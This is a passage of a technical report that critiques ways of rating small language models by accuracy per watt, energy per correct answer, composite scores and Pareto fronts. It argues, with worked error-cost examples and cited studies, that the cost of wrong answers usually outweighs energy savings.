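Dividing by accuracy gives an infinite result only if the model gets nothing right. Gao and colleagues argue that it makes a model that fails the task "infinitely expensive", but on a multiple-choice test, a model that has learned nothing still guesses some answers correctly, and those guesses improve its ratio as much as answers it knew would.

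Subtracting the lucky answers solves part of the problem. If c is the accuracy expected from guessing, the corrected accuracy is

(A − c) ÷ (1 − c)

With c at 10%, TinyLlama's corrected accuracy on MMLU-Pro falls just below zero, so its energy per correct answer is no longer meaningful. Qwen2.5 1.5B's accuracy drops to 20%, at 2,456 joules per correct answer, and Phi-3-mini's to 27%, at 4,794 joules. But a model only slightly better than chance can still have the lowest energy per correct answer. A model with 12% accuracy that used 10 joules per answer would have a corrected accuracy of 2.2% and need only 450 joules per correct answer.

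### Why watts can hide the energy used

Intelligence per watt divides accuracy by power, so it ignores time. On GSM8K in the laptop-class setting, Harada and colleagues' measurements give an average power of 43 to 47 watts for every model (energy divided by time). Larger models draw about the same power as smaller ones but take longer to run.

Power draw varies little between the models, so dividing accuracy by watts hardly changes their ranking. Phi-3-mini comes first in both accuracy and accuracy per watt, although it uses almost three times as much energy per answer as Qwen2.5 1.5B. TinyLlama comes last, which makes more sense than its third place on MMLU-Pro by energy per correct answer, but it ranks there only because accuracy per watt is almost equivalent to accuracy here.

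Slowing the processor down makes the problem clearer. With one core at 1.5 gigahertz, the most restricted setting, Qwen2.5 1.5B gave the same answers to the word problems as it did in less restricted settings.

| Qwen2.5 1.5B on GSM8K | Eight cores, 2.5 GHz | One core, 1.5 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 53.5% | 53.5% |
| Seconds per answer | 4.6 | 21.2 |
| Average watts | 43 | 32 |
| Joules per correct answer | 372 | 1,261 |
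| Accuracy per watt | 0.0124 | 0.0168 |

Accuracy per watt improves by 36% on the slower setting, even though the user waits more than four times as long and each correct answer uses 3.4 times as much energy. The example also shows that all of these ratios depend on the machine as well as the model, because the machine affects energy use even when the answers stay the same.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues' own results follow the same pattern. They ran Qwen3 models of 4 to 32 billion parameters on a Mac Studio with Apple's M4 Max chip. Dividing each model's accuracy by its intelligence per watt gives about 350 watts every time, so the measure again ranks the models by accuracy. On NVIDIA's B200, a data-center chip, the 32-billion-parameter model scores 21% higher per watt than the 8-billion one, but the smaller model scores 47% higher per joule. This pair is an exception to Saad-Falcon and colleagues'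 statement that relative rankings hold across their measures.

They also tested a 4-bit Qwen3 4B on an iPhone 16 Pro. It got 38% of the questions right, drew 9.5 watts and took 36.8 seconds per answer. On the Mac Studio, the same model got 44.5% right, drew 240 watts and took 3.5 seconds. These figures give the phone a 22-fold lead in accuracy per watt but only a twofold lead in accuracy per joule, because it takes ten times as long. (The study itself lists a sevenfold lead per watt, which doesn't match the accuracy and power figures it prints.)

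Power matters for a phone because the phone slows down when it gets hot. Saad-Falcon and colleagues recommend the per-watt measure for devices limited by heat and the per-joule measure for energy budgets. A phone is limited by both heat and the energy stored in its battery.

### The 5.3-fold gain

Saad-Falcon and colleagues used intelligence per watt to measure progress between 2023 and 2025. They paired each year's best local model with a leading chip from that year and evaluated each pair on real chat requests, general reasoning problems, MMLU-Pro and a graduate-level test.

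| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral 8x7B | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120B |
| Chip | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Successful answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |

Accuracy per watt rose by a factor of 5.3 from the first figure to the last, because accuracy rose by a factor of 3.1 and average power fell by a factor of 1.7. Accuracy per joule rose more, by a factor of 18, because newer chips also finish sooner. A report on progress can therefore quote either a 5.3-fold or an 18-fold gain for much the same change.

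Neither number is much evidence about models below 3 billion parameters. The study counts models with up to 20 billion active parameters as "local", including gpt-oss-120B, which stores about 120 billion parameters and fits on a Mac Studio with 128 GB of memory but not on any phone. Of the current models the study lists for its main tests, only Gemma 3 1B is clearly under this report's limit. The smallest Qwen3 model tested, with 4 billion parameters, averaged 49.6%.

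### What 88.7% coverage means

The study's best-known result is that local models can handle 88.7% of chat and reasoning requests. Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a request as handled if at least one of more than 20 local models succeeded on it. The best single model, gpt-oss-120B, handled 71.4%.

Adding models can only raise such a figure, even if they guess at random. On a question with ten options, at least one of 20 random guessers picks the right answer 88% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁰). Multiple-choice questions make up a small part of the study's data, so luck can't explain the whole result. But to match the figure, a user would need all the models on the device and a perfect way to pick the right one before seeing any answers. Saad-Falcon and colleagues acknowledge the selection effect when they explain why the local models together beat the best of three commercial models on some tests.

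The definition of success also differed between tests. For the chat requests, another language model judged each answer against one from Qwen3-235B, a much larger open model, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues counted a tie as a success. If both models made the same mistake, the judge could call it a tie. Coverage was 97.8% on chat but 77.0% on the graduate-level questions, which had an answer key.

The coverage of the general reasoning problems is uncertain. It is 88.3% in the main results but 63.0% in the appendix's breakdown by occupation, perhaps because the breakdown includes fewer models. A developer choosing one small model should use that model's own accuracy rather than the combined figure.

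### A recommendation for a model below chance

Islam, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Understanding Energy Footprint and Efficiency of Small Language Model*, tested four 4-bit models on small computers, including the Raspberry Pi 5. They recommend TinyLlama for wearables and for battery-powered devices where saving energy matters most. One of their efficiency measures is accuracy per watt-hour. The table gives this measure for 1,000 questions from MMLU, an older knowledge test with four options per question, on the Raspberry Pi.

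| Model | Right | Watt-hours for the test | Percentage points per watt-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.4% | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 19.0% | 10.9 | 1.7 |
| Phi-3-mini (3.8B) | 62.3% | 65.6 | 0.95 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 30.4% | 32.8 | 0.93 |

TinyLlama scored between 17% and 19% on every device, while guessing would get 25% right. That gap is too large to be bad luck on 1,000 questions. The model may have favored certain letters or written replies that the grading program couldn't read. It still ranks well ahead of Phi-3-mini on the ratio of quality to energy, even though Phi-3-mini got more than three times as many questions right.

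TinyLlama did better on the other two tests. It scored about 42% on HellaSwag, where guessing gets 25%, and about 61% on Winogrande, where guessing gets 50%. Islam and colleagues cite its energy use on Winogrande, 0.110 watt-hours, in its favor, but Llama 3.2 1B used 0.102 watt-hours on the same device and test and scored 65.2% against TinyLlama's 61.0%. TinyLlama used slightly less energy on HellaSwag, but Llama 3.2 1B was about 16 percentage points more accurate there. They name Llama 3.2 1B as the best overall compromise, and there is little reason in their data to choose TinyLlama instead for battery-powered devices.

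The watt-hours appear to be totals for a whole test, so the ratio also depends on the test's length. Asking 2,000 questions instead of 1,000 would double the energy, leave the percentage about the same and halve every model's ratio. Ratios from tests of different lengths therefore can't be compared.

Another of the study's measures, watt-hours per billion parameters, doesn't include accuracy and rewards a model for being large. On the graphics chip of NVIDIA's Jetson Orin Nano, Phi-3-mini used three times as much energy as TinyLlama on average, yet it gets the better score (0.69 against 0.79, where lower is better) because it has more than three times as many parameters.

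### A composite that barely counts quality

Composite scores add further measures, such as speed, and give each a weight. Ngo-Ho, Chauvin and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Sustainability and Performance*, used one to look for an open model that could replace OpenAI's GPT-4o in a customer-service system. The model's job was to check whether a draft reply had support in the supplied material. Their composite, borrowed from an earlier benchmark of compressed models, is

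score = √[w₁(Q/Q₀)² + w₂(T₀/T)² + w₃(E₀/E)²]

Q is quality, T is the time spent generating the answer and E is energy. The values with a zero belong to the reference model, here GPT-4o, and the weights add up to 1. The reference always scores 1, and Ngo-Ho and colleagues treat anything higher as better overall.

If the components of the score are weighted equally, the score of a model that is five times as fast as the reference and uses a tenth of the energy hardly depends on the quality of its answers.

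| Quality relative to the reference | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | √[(1 + 25 + 100) ÷ 3] | 6.48 |
| 0.2 | √[(0.04 + 25 + 100) ÷ 3] | 6.46 |
| 0 | √[(0 + 25 + 100) ÷ 3] | 6.45 |

GPT-4o scored 0.978 out of a maximum of 1 for quality, so the quality term can contribute little more than 1 before weighting. Speed and energy savings have no such limit, and squaring them increases their lead over quality.

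The five-times-faster model is hypothetical, since GPT-4o was the fastest model in the study, but the flaw also affects the real results. Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, used 456 joules per request, compared with an estimated 1,499 for GPT-4o. It scored 0.956 for quality but took 50 seconds to generate an answer, compared with 0.58 seconds for GPT-4o. With equal weights, the formula gives it 1.98, almost twice the reference score, and would still give it 1.90 if its quality were zero.

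Ngo-Ho and colleagues tried different weights and found that the ranking stayed stable as long as speed and energy each had at least 2% of the weight. It changed only when quality had all the weight, which moved Qwen3-32B from eighth place to first. A user who cares almost entirely about quality therefore gets nearly the same recommendation as one who cares mostly about energy, so the stability is less reassuring than it would usually be.

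Multiplying the three ratios instead of adding them would give a model with zero quality a score of zero, but the other two ratios could still outweigh low quality. The hypothetical model with a fifth of the reference's quality would score 2.15, the cube root of 0.2 × 5 × 10, about twice the reference's score.

Gao and colleagues limit the problem differently, by rescaling speed, delay, price, quality and reliability to run from 0 to 1 so that no single advantage can grow without limit. They then add these scores with weights that depend on the use. Quality gets 45% of the weight for reasoning, 40% for programming and 20% for ordinary chat. When they removed quality from the chat score, half of the top ten changed, but a service that came last in quality and first in everything else would still score 0.80 out of 1 for chat.

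### Counting medals

*SLM-Bench* (Pham, Kieu and colleagues, 2025) compares 15 models of up to 7 billion parameters on 23 datasets. It awards gold, silver and bronze medals for each measure on each dataset, then counts the medals to avoid adding unlike quantities.

The choice of measures implicitly gives resource use more weight than quality. On 20 of the datasets, two measures concern correctness (accuracy and F1) and five concern resources: running time, number of calculations, cost, carbon emissions and energy. The other three datasets, which involve writing text or extracting topics, have four measures of text quality and the same five for resources. On one type of hardware, 52 of the 167 gold medals (31%) are therefore for quality. A model that used the fewest resources on every dataset would win the other 115 even if its answers were the worst.

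The five resource measures also overlap heavily. A model that finishes sooner usually uses less energy, which lowers its emissions, and it costs less to run on a rented server. A model can therefore win several medals for one advantage. The correctness measures overlap too, but there are only two of them.

Llama 3.2 1B won the most gold medals, followed by GPT-Neo-1.3B, a model from 2021. Phi-3, with 3.8 billion parameters, was near the bottom, although it was the most accurate model on all three of Islam and colleagues' tests. One would expect this pattern from a count that favors low resource use, but it doesn't prove that GPT-Neo won its medals through low resource use. Pham and colleagues also publish separate results for correctness and resource use, which are more helpful to someone choosing a model.

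Medals also don't reflect the size of a lead, so a model that wins by a tenth of a percentage point gets the same gold as one that wins by 30 points. The resource figures are for fine-tuning on each dataset, so they don't show how much energy a model uses to answer a question on a phone.

### The case for a single number

Saad-Falcon and colleagues have a good reason to want a single measure. Whether people can move their requests from data centers to their own devices depends on both how well small models answer and how efficiently the devices run them. A single measure lets researchers compare many combinations of model and chip, and track progress when both change at once.

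They draw an analogy with the history of computing. Between 1946 and 2009, the number of calculations a computer could do per unit of energy doubled about every 18 months. Work moved from mainframes to personal computers once the smaller machines could meet people's needs within their power limits, long before they matched mainframes in performance. A similar measure for language models might show when the same shift becomes practical.

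The analogy is imperfect because two language models can differ in whether they answer the same question correctly, while a personal computer and a mainframe gave the same answer to the same sum. Calculations per joule was therefore a fair way to compare the computers, but a less accurate language model can score higher on accuracy per watt if it uses little enough power. The historical argument also depends on the smaller machines meeting people's needs, and accuracy per watt doesn't include a minimum standard of that kind.

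Harada and colleagues did not combine their four measures into one score. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5 1.5B used 38% as much energy per answer as Mistral 7B, the most accurate model. Qwen's accuracy was 28.2% and Mistral's was 34.6%, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the word problems, Qwen2.5 1.5B used 35% as much energy as Phi-3-mini, the most accurate model there, but its accuracy was 13 percentage points lower. A single score would have hidden that the energy savings were almost the same in both cases, while only the second clearly came with more wrong answers.

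## When an energy saving is worth the extra errors

Qwen2.5 1.5B uses less energy than Phi-3-mini but makes more errors on the word problems. Whether the saving is worth the extra errors depends on how serious the consequences of a wrong answer are, which the usual ratios of quality to energy don't account for.

### The argument for the thriftier model

Someone who prefers Qwen might argue as follows:

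1. Energy matters, because using it drains batteries, costs money and causes emissions.
2. Right answers per joule measure how much value a model delivers for its energy.
3. Qwen gives more right answers per joule than Phi-3-mini.
4. So Qwen is the better model, and its low energy use makes up for its extra errors.

The first premise is true, and the measurements support the third. The second premise holds only for someone who has a fixed amount of energy, an unlimited supply of equally useful questions and no reason to mind a wrong answer. That person gets the most correct answers by choosing the model with the best ratio of correct answers to energy used.

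Most people have a certain number of questions and want good answers to them. Wrong answers also harm them, because they act on those answers or spend time checking them. The ratio of accuracy to energy counts a wrong answer only as wasted energy. Using it to justify a smaller model therefore assumes that wrong answers do no other harm.

### The price at which the saving wins

To drop that premise, let V be the value of a right answer, L the loss from a wrong one and c the price of a joule, all in money. If a model is right with probability A and uses E joules per answer, each question is worth on average

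A × V − (1 − A) × L − c × E

Now compare a thrifty model (A₁, E₁) with a more accurate one that uses more energy (A₂, E₂). Subtracting one value from the other shows that the more accurate model wins when

(A₂ − A₁) × (V + L) > c × (E₂ − E₁)

We add V and L because each extra right answer replaces a wrong one, so the user gains V and avoids L.

The table applies this to 1,000 word problems, using an electricity price of $0.20 per kilowatt-hour and the accuracy, energy and time that Harada and colleagues measured in their laptop-class setting. Phi-3-mini is slightly above this report's size limit.

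| Per 1,000 questions | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-3-mini | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 535 | 665 | 130 |
| Energy (kWh) | 0.055 | 0.160 | 0.105 |
| Electricity | 1.1 cents | 3.2 cents | 2.1 cents |
| Time | 77 minutes | 209 minutes | 133 minutes |

Phi-3-mini's 130 extra right answers cost 2.1 cents of electricity, or 0.016 cents each. Qwen's saving is worth its extra errors only if V + L is below 0.016 cents. A person paid $15 an hour earns that much in 0.04 seconds, which is less time than it takes to notice a wrong answer.

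The threshold depends on the assumptions, but it doesn't change enough to matter. The energy figures cover only the processor. If the rest of the computer used as much energy as the processor, the threshold would double to 0.032 cents. On one slow processor core, where both models use much more energy, it would be 0.076 cents.

The rule assumes that both models answer every question. If one sometimes declines, its right and wrong answers have to be counted separately, as in the earlier scoring with a penalty for errors.

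### Putting a price on errors

Zellinger and Thomson use a similar formula to compare models in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025). They add the price of running the model to a price for each error, each second of waiting and each question the model declines. The price of an error is what a user would pay to avoid it. For illustration, they suggest more than $100 for a model that takes notes in a hospital and perhaps $1 for one that runs a shop's search box.

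They also estimate what an error costs in medical diagnosis. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000 on average. They estimate that there is one error per 100 diagnoses and one suit per 100,000, and that two-thirds of suits involve a real error. About one error in 1,500 then leads to a suit, so an average error costs $333. Elsewhere they round this up to about $1,000. Both figures are probably too low, because they leave out the harm to patients who never sue. But even $333 is two million times the threshold in the word-problem example.

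In one experiment, six large models answered difficult competition mathematics questions. The reasoning models made far fewer errors but cost 10 to 100 times as much per question. They were the better choice if an error cost more than 20 cents, according to the detailed results (the paper's abstract gives 1 cent). When waiting time was also priced, at up to $5 a minute, the reasoning models were generally the better choice only if an error cost more than $10.

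Zellinger and Thomson conclude that anyone automating meaningful human work should usually choose the most powerful model available, because errors cost much more than computing. Their evidence comes from large models that people rent online, so it doesn't show which models a phone can run. But their reasoning applies even more strongly to small models, because the electricity to run one costs less than an online model's fee.

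### Batteries, connections, privacy, speed and scale

Defenders of the thriftier model have several good replies.

For someone who can't recharge their phone, such as a hiker on a mountain, battery charge matters more than the price of electricity. Suppose the phone has 54,000 joules available and the two models use about 199 and 576 joules per answer, as in the table.

| Questions to answer | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Phi-3-mini |
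|---|---|---|
| 50 | 27 right, 23 wrong | 33 right, 17 wrong |
| 200 | 107 right, 93 wrong | 62 right, 31 wrong, 107 unanswered |

Both models can answer 50 questions on one charge, so Phi-3-mini is better and its worse ratio does not matter. Qwen gets more right only if the person has more than about 115 questions. With 200 questions, Qwen gives 45 more right answers but also 62 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice only if a wrong answer does less than about three-quarters as much harm as a right one does good.

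Charging also wears out the battery, so battery power costs more than power from the wall. If a 15-watt-hour battery lasts 1,000 charges and costs $100 to replace, the wear adds about $6.70 per kilowatt-hour. That raises the threshold from 0.016 cents to about half a cent, which is still very little for most questions people ask.

**The user may have no network connection.** Large online models are then unavailable, so the alternative to a small model may be no answer at all. An answer is worth having in this case if A × V is greater than (1 − A) × L, where A is the model's accuracy, V is the value of a right answer and L is the loss from a wrong one. Qwen, at 53.5% accuracy, meets this condition if L is no more than 1.15 times V. TinyLlama got 2.5% of the same problems right, so it meets the condition only if L is less than 3% of V.

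Privacy can rule out online models. For example, a hospital may be unable to send patients' records to an outside company. But privacy isn't a reason to choose Qwen over Phi-3-mini, since both can run on the hospital's own computers.

Qwen's speed is a much stronger argument for using it than the price of electricity. Phi-3-mini takes 8 seconds longer per answer, and 8 seconds of a $15-an-hour worker's time costs 3.3 cents, about 1,600 times as much as the extra energy. If the worker waits for the answer, Qwen is the better choice unless V + L is above about 25 cents. Its advantage shrinks if the worker can do something else in the meantime.

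Answering more questions does not change the threshold, because the savings and the errors grow together. Over a billion questions, Qwen would save about 105,000 kilowatt-hours, worth $21,000, but it would also give 130 million more wrong answers. If people lost one second on each, they would lose 36,000 hours in total. Counting emissions could raise the threshold, because the price of electricity may not cover the damage they do. If the true cost of electricity were five times its price, the threshold would rise to 0.08 cents per extra wrong answer.

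Apart from scale, these replies mostly describe limits. The model has to fit on the device, keep the text there, finish before the user gives up and leave some charge in the battery. The best choice under such limits is the most accurate model that meets them all. That may not be the model with the best ratio, because energy savings continue to improve the ratio after the limit has been met.

### Pareto fronts

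A Pareto front compares models without weighting energy against errors. One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The front consists of the models that no other model dominates.

*How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) gives an example with three small models. Its energy figures include the energy used to process the prompt.

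| Model | Joules per answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 80 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 93 | 64% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 177 | 76% |

Choosing Qwen, the smallest model, to save energy would have given worse answers and used more energy than choosing Gemma, which has about four times as many parameters. No model beats Gemma or Llama on both accuracy and energy use. Llama is more accurate, but Gemma uses less energy. A 54,000-joule battery would cover about 680 answers from Gemma or 305 from Llama, so even with Llama it would easily be enough for someone who asks 30 questions a day.

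A Pareto front of accuracy and energy use helps rule out bad choices. Harada and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 1.5B solved 48.8% of a set of programming problems and Mistral 7B solved 42.7%. The difference was not statistically significant, but Qwen used a fifth as much energy, so it is preferable on those problems regardless of how serious an error would be.

However, the model that uses the least energy is always on the front, however bad its answers are. Even a program that guessed at random would be on it, because it would use less energy than any language model. TinyLlama is on Harada and colleagues' front for the word problems, although it got only 2.5% of them right. By the error-cost rule, it would beat Qwen2.5 1.5B only if V + L were below 0.0006 cents.

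Which models are on the front also depends on how energy is measured. Harada and colleagues used energy per token, along with time per token and memory, and Gemma 2B was not on their front for word problems. But its answers were short, so it used less energy per answer than Qwen2.5 1.5B. Gemma 2B would be on a front of accuracy and energy per answer, with 9.5% of its answers right.

Zellinger and Thomson criticize fronts mainly because a front can't rank a cheap, error-prone model against an expensive, accurate one. They show that, under certain mathematical conditions, every point on the front is the best choice for some set of prices. A front can therefore shorten the list of candidates, but choosing among them still requires a price for errors or a limit on resources.

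### 86 models, with quality and energy kept apart

In the largest study of this trade-off, *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs* (October 2026), Yang and Armour tested 86 models with 0.8 to 400 billion parameters on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming, science and tool use. They counted a model tested with its reasoning mode on and off as two configurations, for 134 in all. They measured the energy the graphics chips used to answer the test questions, including any reasoning.

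The researchers chose not to divide score by energy, because that ratio can favor configurations that use little energy but score poorly. Dividing energy by the number of correct answers has another problem, which is that it gives very high values for models that get almost nothing right. On AIME, a mathematics contest, the researchers' figures for energy per correct answer ranged from 0.54 to 815 watt-hours, but the maximum was 50 watt-hours when models below 5% accuracy were excluded.

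**Only 21 of the 82 configurations in the main comparison were on their group's front.** The comparison had three groups, based on how much memory the configurations needed. The median configuration off the front used 2.6 to 4.8 times as much energy, depending on the group, as another that scored at least as well. The largest difference was a factor of 27. IBM's Granite 4.2 30B scored 77.6 with reasoning and used 1,307 watt-hours on an average test, while Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B scored 79.5 without reasoning and used 49.

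These fronts are fairly stable. When Yang and Armour varied the scores and energy figures at random within their margins of error, 18 of the 21 configurations stayed on the front at least 85% of the time.

A user can therefore often save a great deal of energy without accepting any extra errors by avoiding dominated models. The user has to trade accuracy against energy only when choosing among the few models that remain.

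Turning on reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average across 44 pairs and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. The score fell in eight pairs. Results differed greatly between model families, with NVIDIA's Nemotron models gaining a median of 20.6 points and Alibaba's Qwen models losing 0.7.

Some of these losses came from answers that were cut off at the length limit, which was 32,000 tokens on the hardest tests. With reasoning on, 17% of answers reached the limit, compared with 3% with it off. For the four Qwen configurations that lost the most, the share was 25% to 62%. When Yang and Armour raised the limit for four reasoning configurations, AIME scores rose by 7 to 25 points. The longer answers used 1.1 to 6.1 times as much energy on AIME and a programming test.

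Reasoning models scored highest in all three groups, but in each group a model without reasoning came within five points using between a sixth and a quarter of the energy. Whether the higher score justifies the extra energy depends on how serious an error would be.

**Counting tokens was a poor substitute for measuring energy.** Ranking configurations by token count put 18% to 24% of pairs in the wrong order. Gemma 3 12B and Gemma 4 E2B generated almost the same number of tokens, but their energy use differed by a factor of 23.

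**Hardware cost far more than electricity.** For models that need up to 96 GB of memory, Yang and Armour estimated $24,000 to $34,000 for enough chips to match the speed of one high-end workstation card. Running them nonstop for a year would use $500 to $1,700 of electricity.

The study offers much less evidence on small models. Only three of its 86 models have fewer than 3 billion parameters: Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-2B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. They account for four of the 134 configurations. Yang and Armour plot these alongside models of up to about 30 billion parameters and draw no separate conclusion about them. Two other families have models labeled "3B", but their files are large enough to hold more than 3.5 billion parameters.

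The chips also processed many questions at once, while a phone normally processes one. When Yang and Armour gave seven large configurations one question at a time, energy per token rose by a factor of 6.6 on average, with individual increases ranging from 2.9 to 18.5 times. Because the increase varied so much between configurations, it could change which models are on the front, so phone developers can't rely on the study's rankings.

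A smaller study, *Energy-Aware Multilingual Evaluation of Large Language Models* (De Zarzà, Liz and colleagues, 2026), found even fewer configurations worth considering. It tested five models of 3.8 to 7.3 billion parameters on 79 reasoning problems in 13 languages. Only four of the 65 combinations of model and language were on the Pareto front. Three used Mistral 7B, at the low-energy end, and one used Phi-4 mini, at the high-quality end. Energy use and answer quality had almost no correlation (0.11).

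### Quality floors

A quality floor excludes models like TinyLlama by requiring a minimum quality before energy use is compared. The best-known example is MLPerf, a set of industry tests of how fast computers run AI models, organized by the consortium MLCommons. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand, Rajan and colleagues, 2024) describes MLPerf's energy measurements, which cover systems from tiny sensors to data centers. Every MLPerf test has a minimum accuracy, and a company that misses it can't submit a result, however little energy its system uses.

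The accuracy floor is usually 99% or 99.9% of the uncompressed model's score, according to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*. Every company in the main division has to run the same model, and the floor stops them from compressing it until it is fast but unreliable. When MLCommons (2026) required a technique for generating text faster in one of its tests, it kept the accuracy checks from the previous round.

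Raising the floor slightly can greatly reduce energy efficiency. BERT, an older language model, scores 90.9 on its test, so the two floors are less than one point apart. Yet Tschand and colleagues found that data-center systems at the higher floor were on average half as energy-efficient as those at the lower one. On newer chips that support a more suitable 8-bit number format, systems at the higher floor were about 85% as efficient as those at the lower one.

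A relative floor like MLPerf's works for comparing computers that run the same model. It doesn't help someone choose between models, because a model can pass by keeping 99% of a bad score. A compressed TinyLlama would pass with 2.48% of the word problems right. Someone choosing a small model therefore needs to set an absolute floor for the task. MLPerf also had no standard way to measure the energy use of phones in 2024.

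The earlier rule for when a guess is worthwhile could also set the minimum acceptable accuracy, at L/(V + L), where V is the value of a right answer and L is the loss from an error. If the loss is three times the value, the minimum is 75%, and both Qwen2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini would fall below that on the word problems.

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, the minimum acceptable accuracy is 50%. Qwen got 53.5% of 200 questions right, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be below that minimum. A developer should either test on more questions or require a score well above 50%.

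A model that meets the floor may still not be good enough. Under the error-cost rule, the best choice is still the most accurate model that meets the floor and fits the device, unless its gain in accuracy is tiny or the wait for its answers is long.

### Accuracy per dollar in medicine

*From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, November 2026) shows the effect of ranking models by a ratio on a medical task, where errors are serious. The study tested 14 models on 3,076 multiple-choice questions from four medical tests. The models range from 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters, so none is small by this report's definition. The study labels one model from each company "smaller" and one "larger", and DeepSeek's "smaller" model has 284 billion parameters.

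Human experts would score about 86.5% on the three tests that have an expert score. The table shows what it cost to rent some of the models online.

| Model | Parameters | Right | Cost per 1,000 right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8 billion | 65.2% | $0.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 21 billion | 77.0% | $0.20 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 284 billion | 86.8% | $0.32 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | undisclosed | 88.3% | $2.18 |

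Llama 3.1 8B gives the most correct answers per dollar, but it gets more than a third of the questions wrong and scores 21 points below the experts. DeepSeek V4 Flash is the only "smaller" model that reaches the expert score.

When the fee per question replaces the energy cost, the error-cost rule reverses the ranking. Moving from Llama to DeepSeek costs an extra 0.02 cents per question and raises accuracy by 21.6 points, so it pays off once V + L exceeds 0.1 cents. Moving from DeepSeek to Qwen 3.7 Plus adds only 1.5 points for seven times the price, so it pays off once V + L exceeds about 11 cents. If an error in diagnosis costs $333, the most expensive of these four models is easily worth its price, provided its small lead is real.

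Models with fewer parameters didn't always cost less per correct answer. Qwen 3.5 9B generated about three times as much text as most of the other models and cost $1.09 per 1,000 correct answers, more than three times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash. MedGemma 4B, the smallest model, cost $3.26 per 1,000, although it ran through a different provider with its own prices.

Nananukul and Kejriwal accept that many hospitals have little choice about model size, because privacy rules may require a model that runs on the hospital's own computers. But local models differ widely in accuracy. On US licensing exam questions, Qwen 3.5 9B got 91.9% right and Llama 3.1 8B got 67.5%, while experts score 87%. MedGemma 4B, with half as many parameters as Llama, got 85.6%. A hospital that picked Llama for its accuracy per dollar would score 24 points lower than with Qwen, with no gain in privacy.

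Multiple-choice scores also overstate every model's ability. When Nananukul and Kejriwal removed the answer options from three of the tests, average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and the gap between smaller and larger models grew from 10.1 to 13.4 points. Clinical questions don't come with answer options, so a hospital should set its accuracy floor using open-ended questions.

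## Retrying, checking and passing questions on

Someone who picks a small model to save energy could use the saving to improve its answers. A small model that uses a tenth of a larger model's energy per answer can answer the same question ten times with the same energy. It can also answer the easy questions and pass the hard ones to the larger model.

### What ten tries can do

Suppose each try is right with probability p and the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of k tries is right is

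1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that is right 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of giving at least one right answer in ten tries, at ten times the energy. If software can check each answer and stop at the first right one, the model makes only 4.5 tries on average. Even ten times the electricity usually costs far less than an error, so battery charge and waiting time are the tighter limits.

The formula also assumes that the model has a 20% chance on every question. If the model instead always got one question in five right and always failed the rest, it would still average 20% on a single try, but ten tries would not raise its score. If it had a 40% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the others, ten tries would raise its score to about 50%.

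In practice, models face a mixture of such questions. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) sampled 10,000 answers to each of a set of mathematics problems and found that, for many problems, right answers appeared but were rare. More tries help with those problems only if there is a way to pick out the right answer from the wrong ones.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Unit tests can check a computer program. Checking a factual answer, such as the year a bridge opened, requires a reliable source, and a developer who has one could include it in the original prompt.

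Even a good checker limits what retrying can achieve. Suppose it accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers from the 20% model, it accepts 20 right ones and 8 wrong ones, so 71% of the accepted answers are right. More tries make it likelier that the checker accepts something, but they don't change that share. If f is the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, the ceiling is

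p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × f)

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) shows that such a ceiling exists wherever the checker sometimes accepts wrong answers. The ceiling is lower for weaker models. With the same checker, a model that is right 60% of the time reaches 94%. Unit tests also sometimes accept wrong programs, because they cover a limited number of cases.

A small model can also check answers, but it often does so poorly. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) had Llama models check calculations with three-digit numbers. The 1-billion-parameter model became much less reliable as the calculations grew longer, while the 3-billion-parameter model stayed stable. Letting the smaller model write and run code removed most of the drop in reliability.

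One method has the small model turn each solution's calculations into code. Software runs the code and discards solutions with calculation errors, and the small model then scores the rest. By generating many solutions and checking them this way, Llama 3.2 1B beat Llama 3.1 8B on a set of competition mathematics problems. However, the small model was trained to check solutions using examples from a larger model, and few subjects are as easy to check with code as arithmetic.

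*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reports an even larger upset: a 1-billion-parameter model, with a separate model scoring its steps, beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500. Kang and colleagues point out that such scorers typically have at least 7 billion parameters, so the whole system isn't small, and any energy comparison has to include the scorer.

### Voting without a checker

Majority voting, also called self-consistency, needs no checker. The model answers several times and the software returns the most common answer. The table shows how often the majority is right on yes-or-no questions if the votes are independent.

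| Votes | Each vote right 60% of the time | Each vote right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Voting amplifies whatever the model already tends to answer. It raises the accuracy of a model that is right 60% of the time and lowers the accuracy of one that is right 40% of the time. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, voting doesn't change the result.

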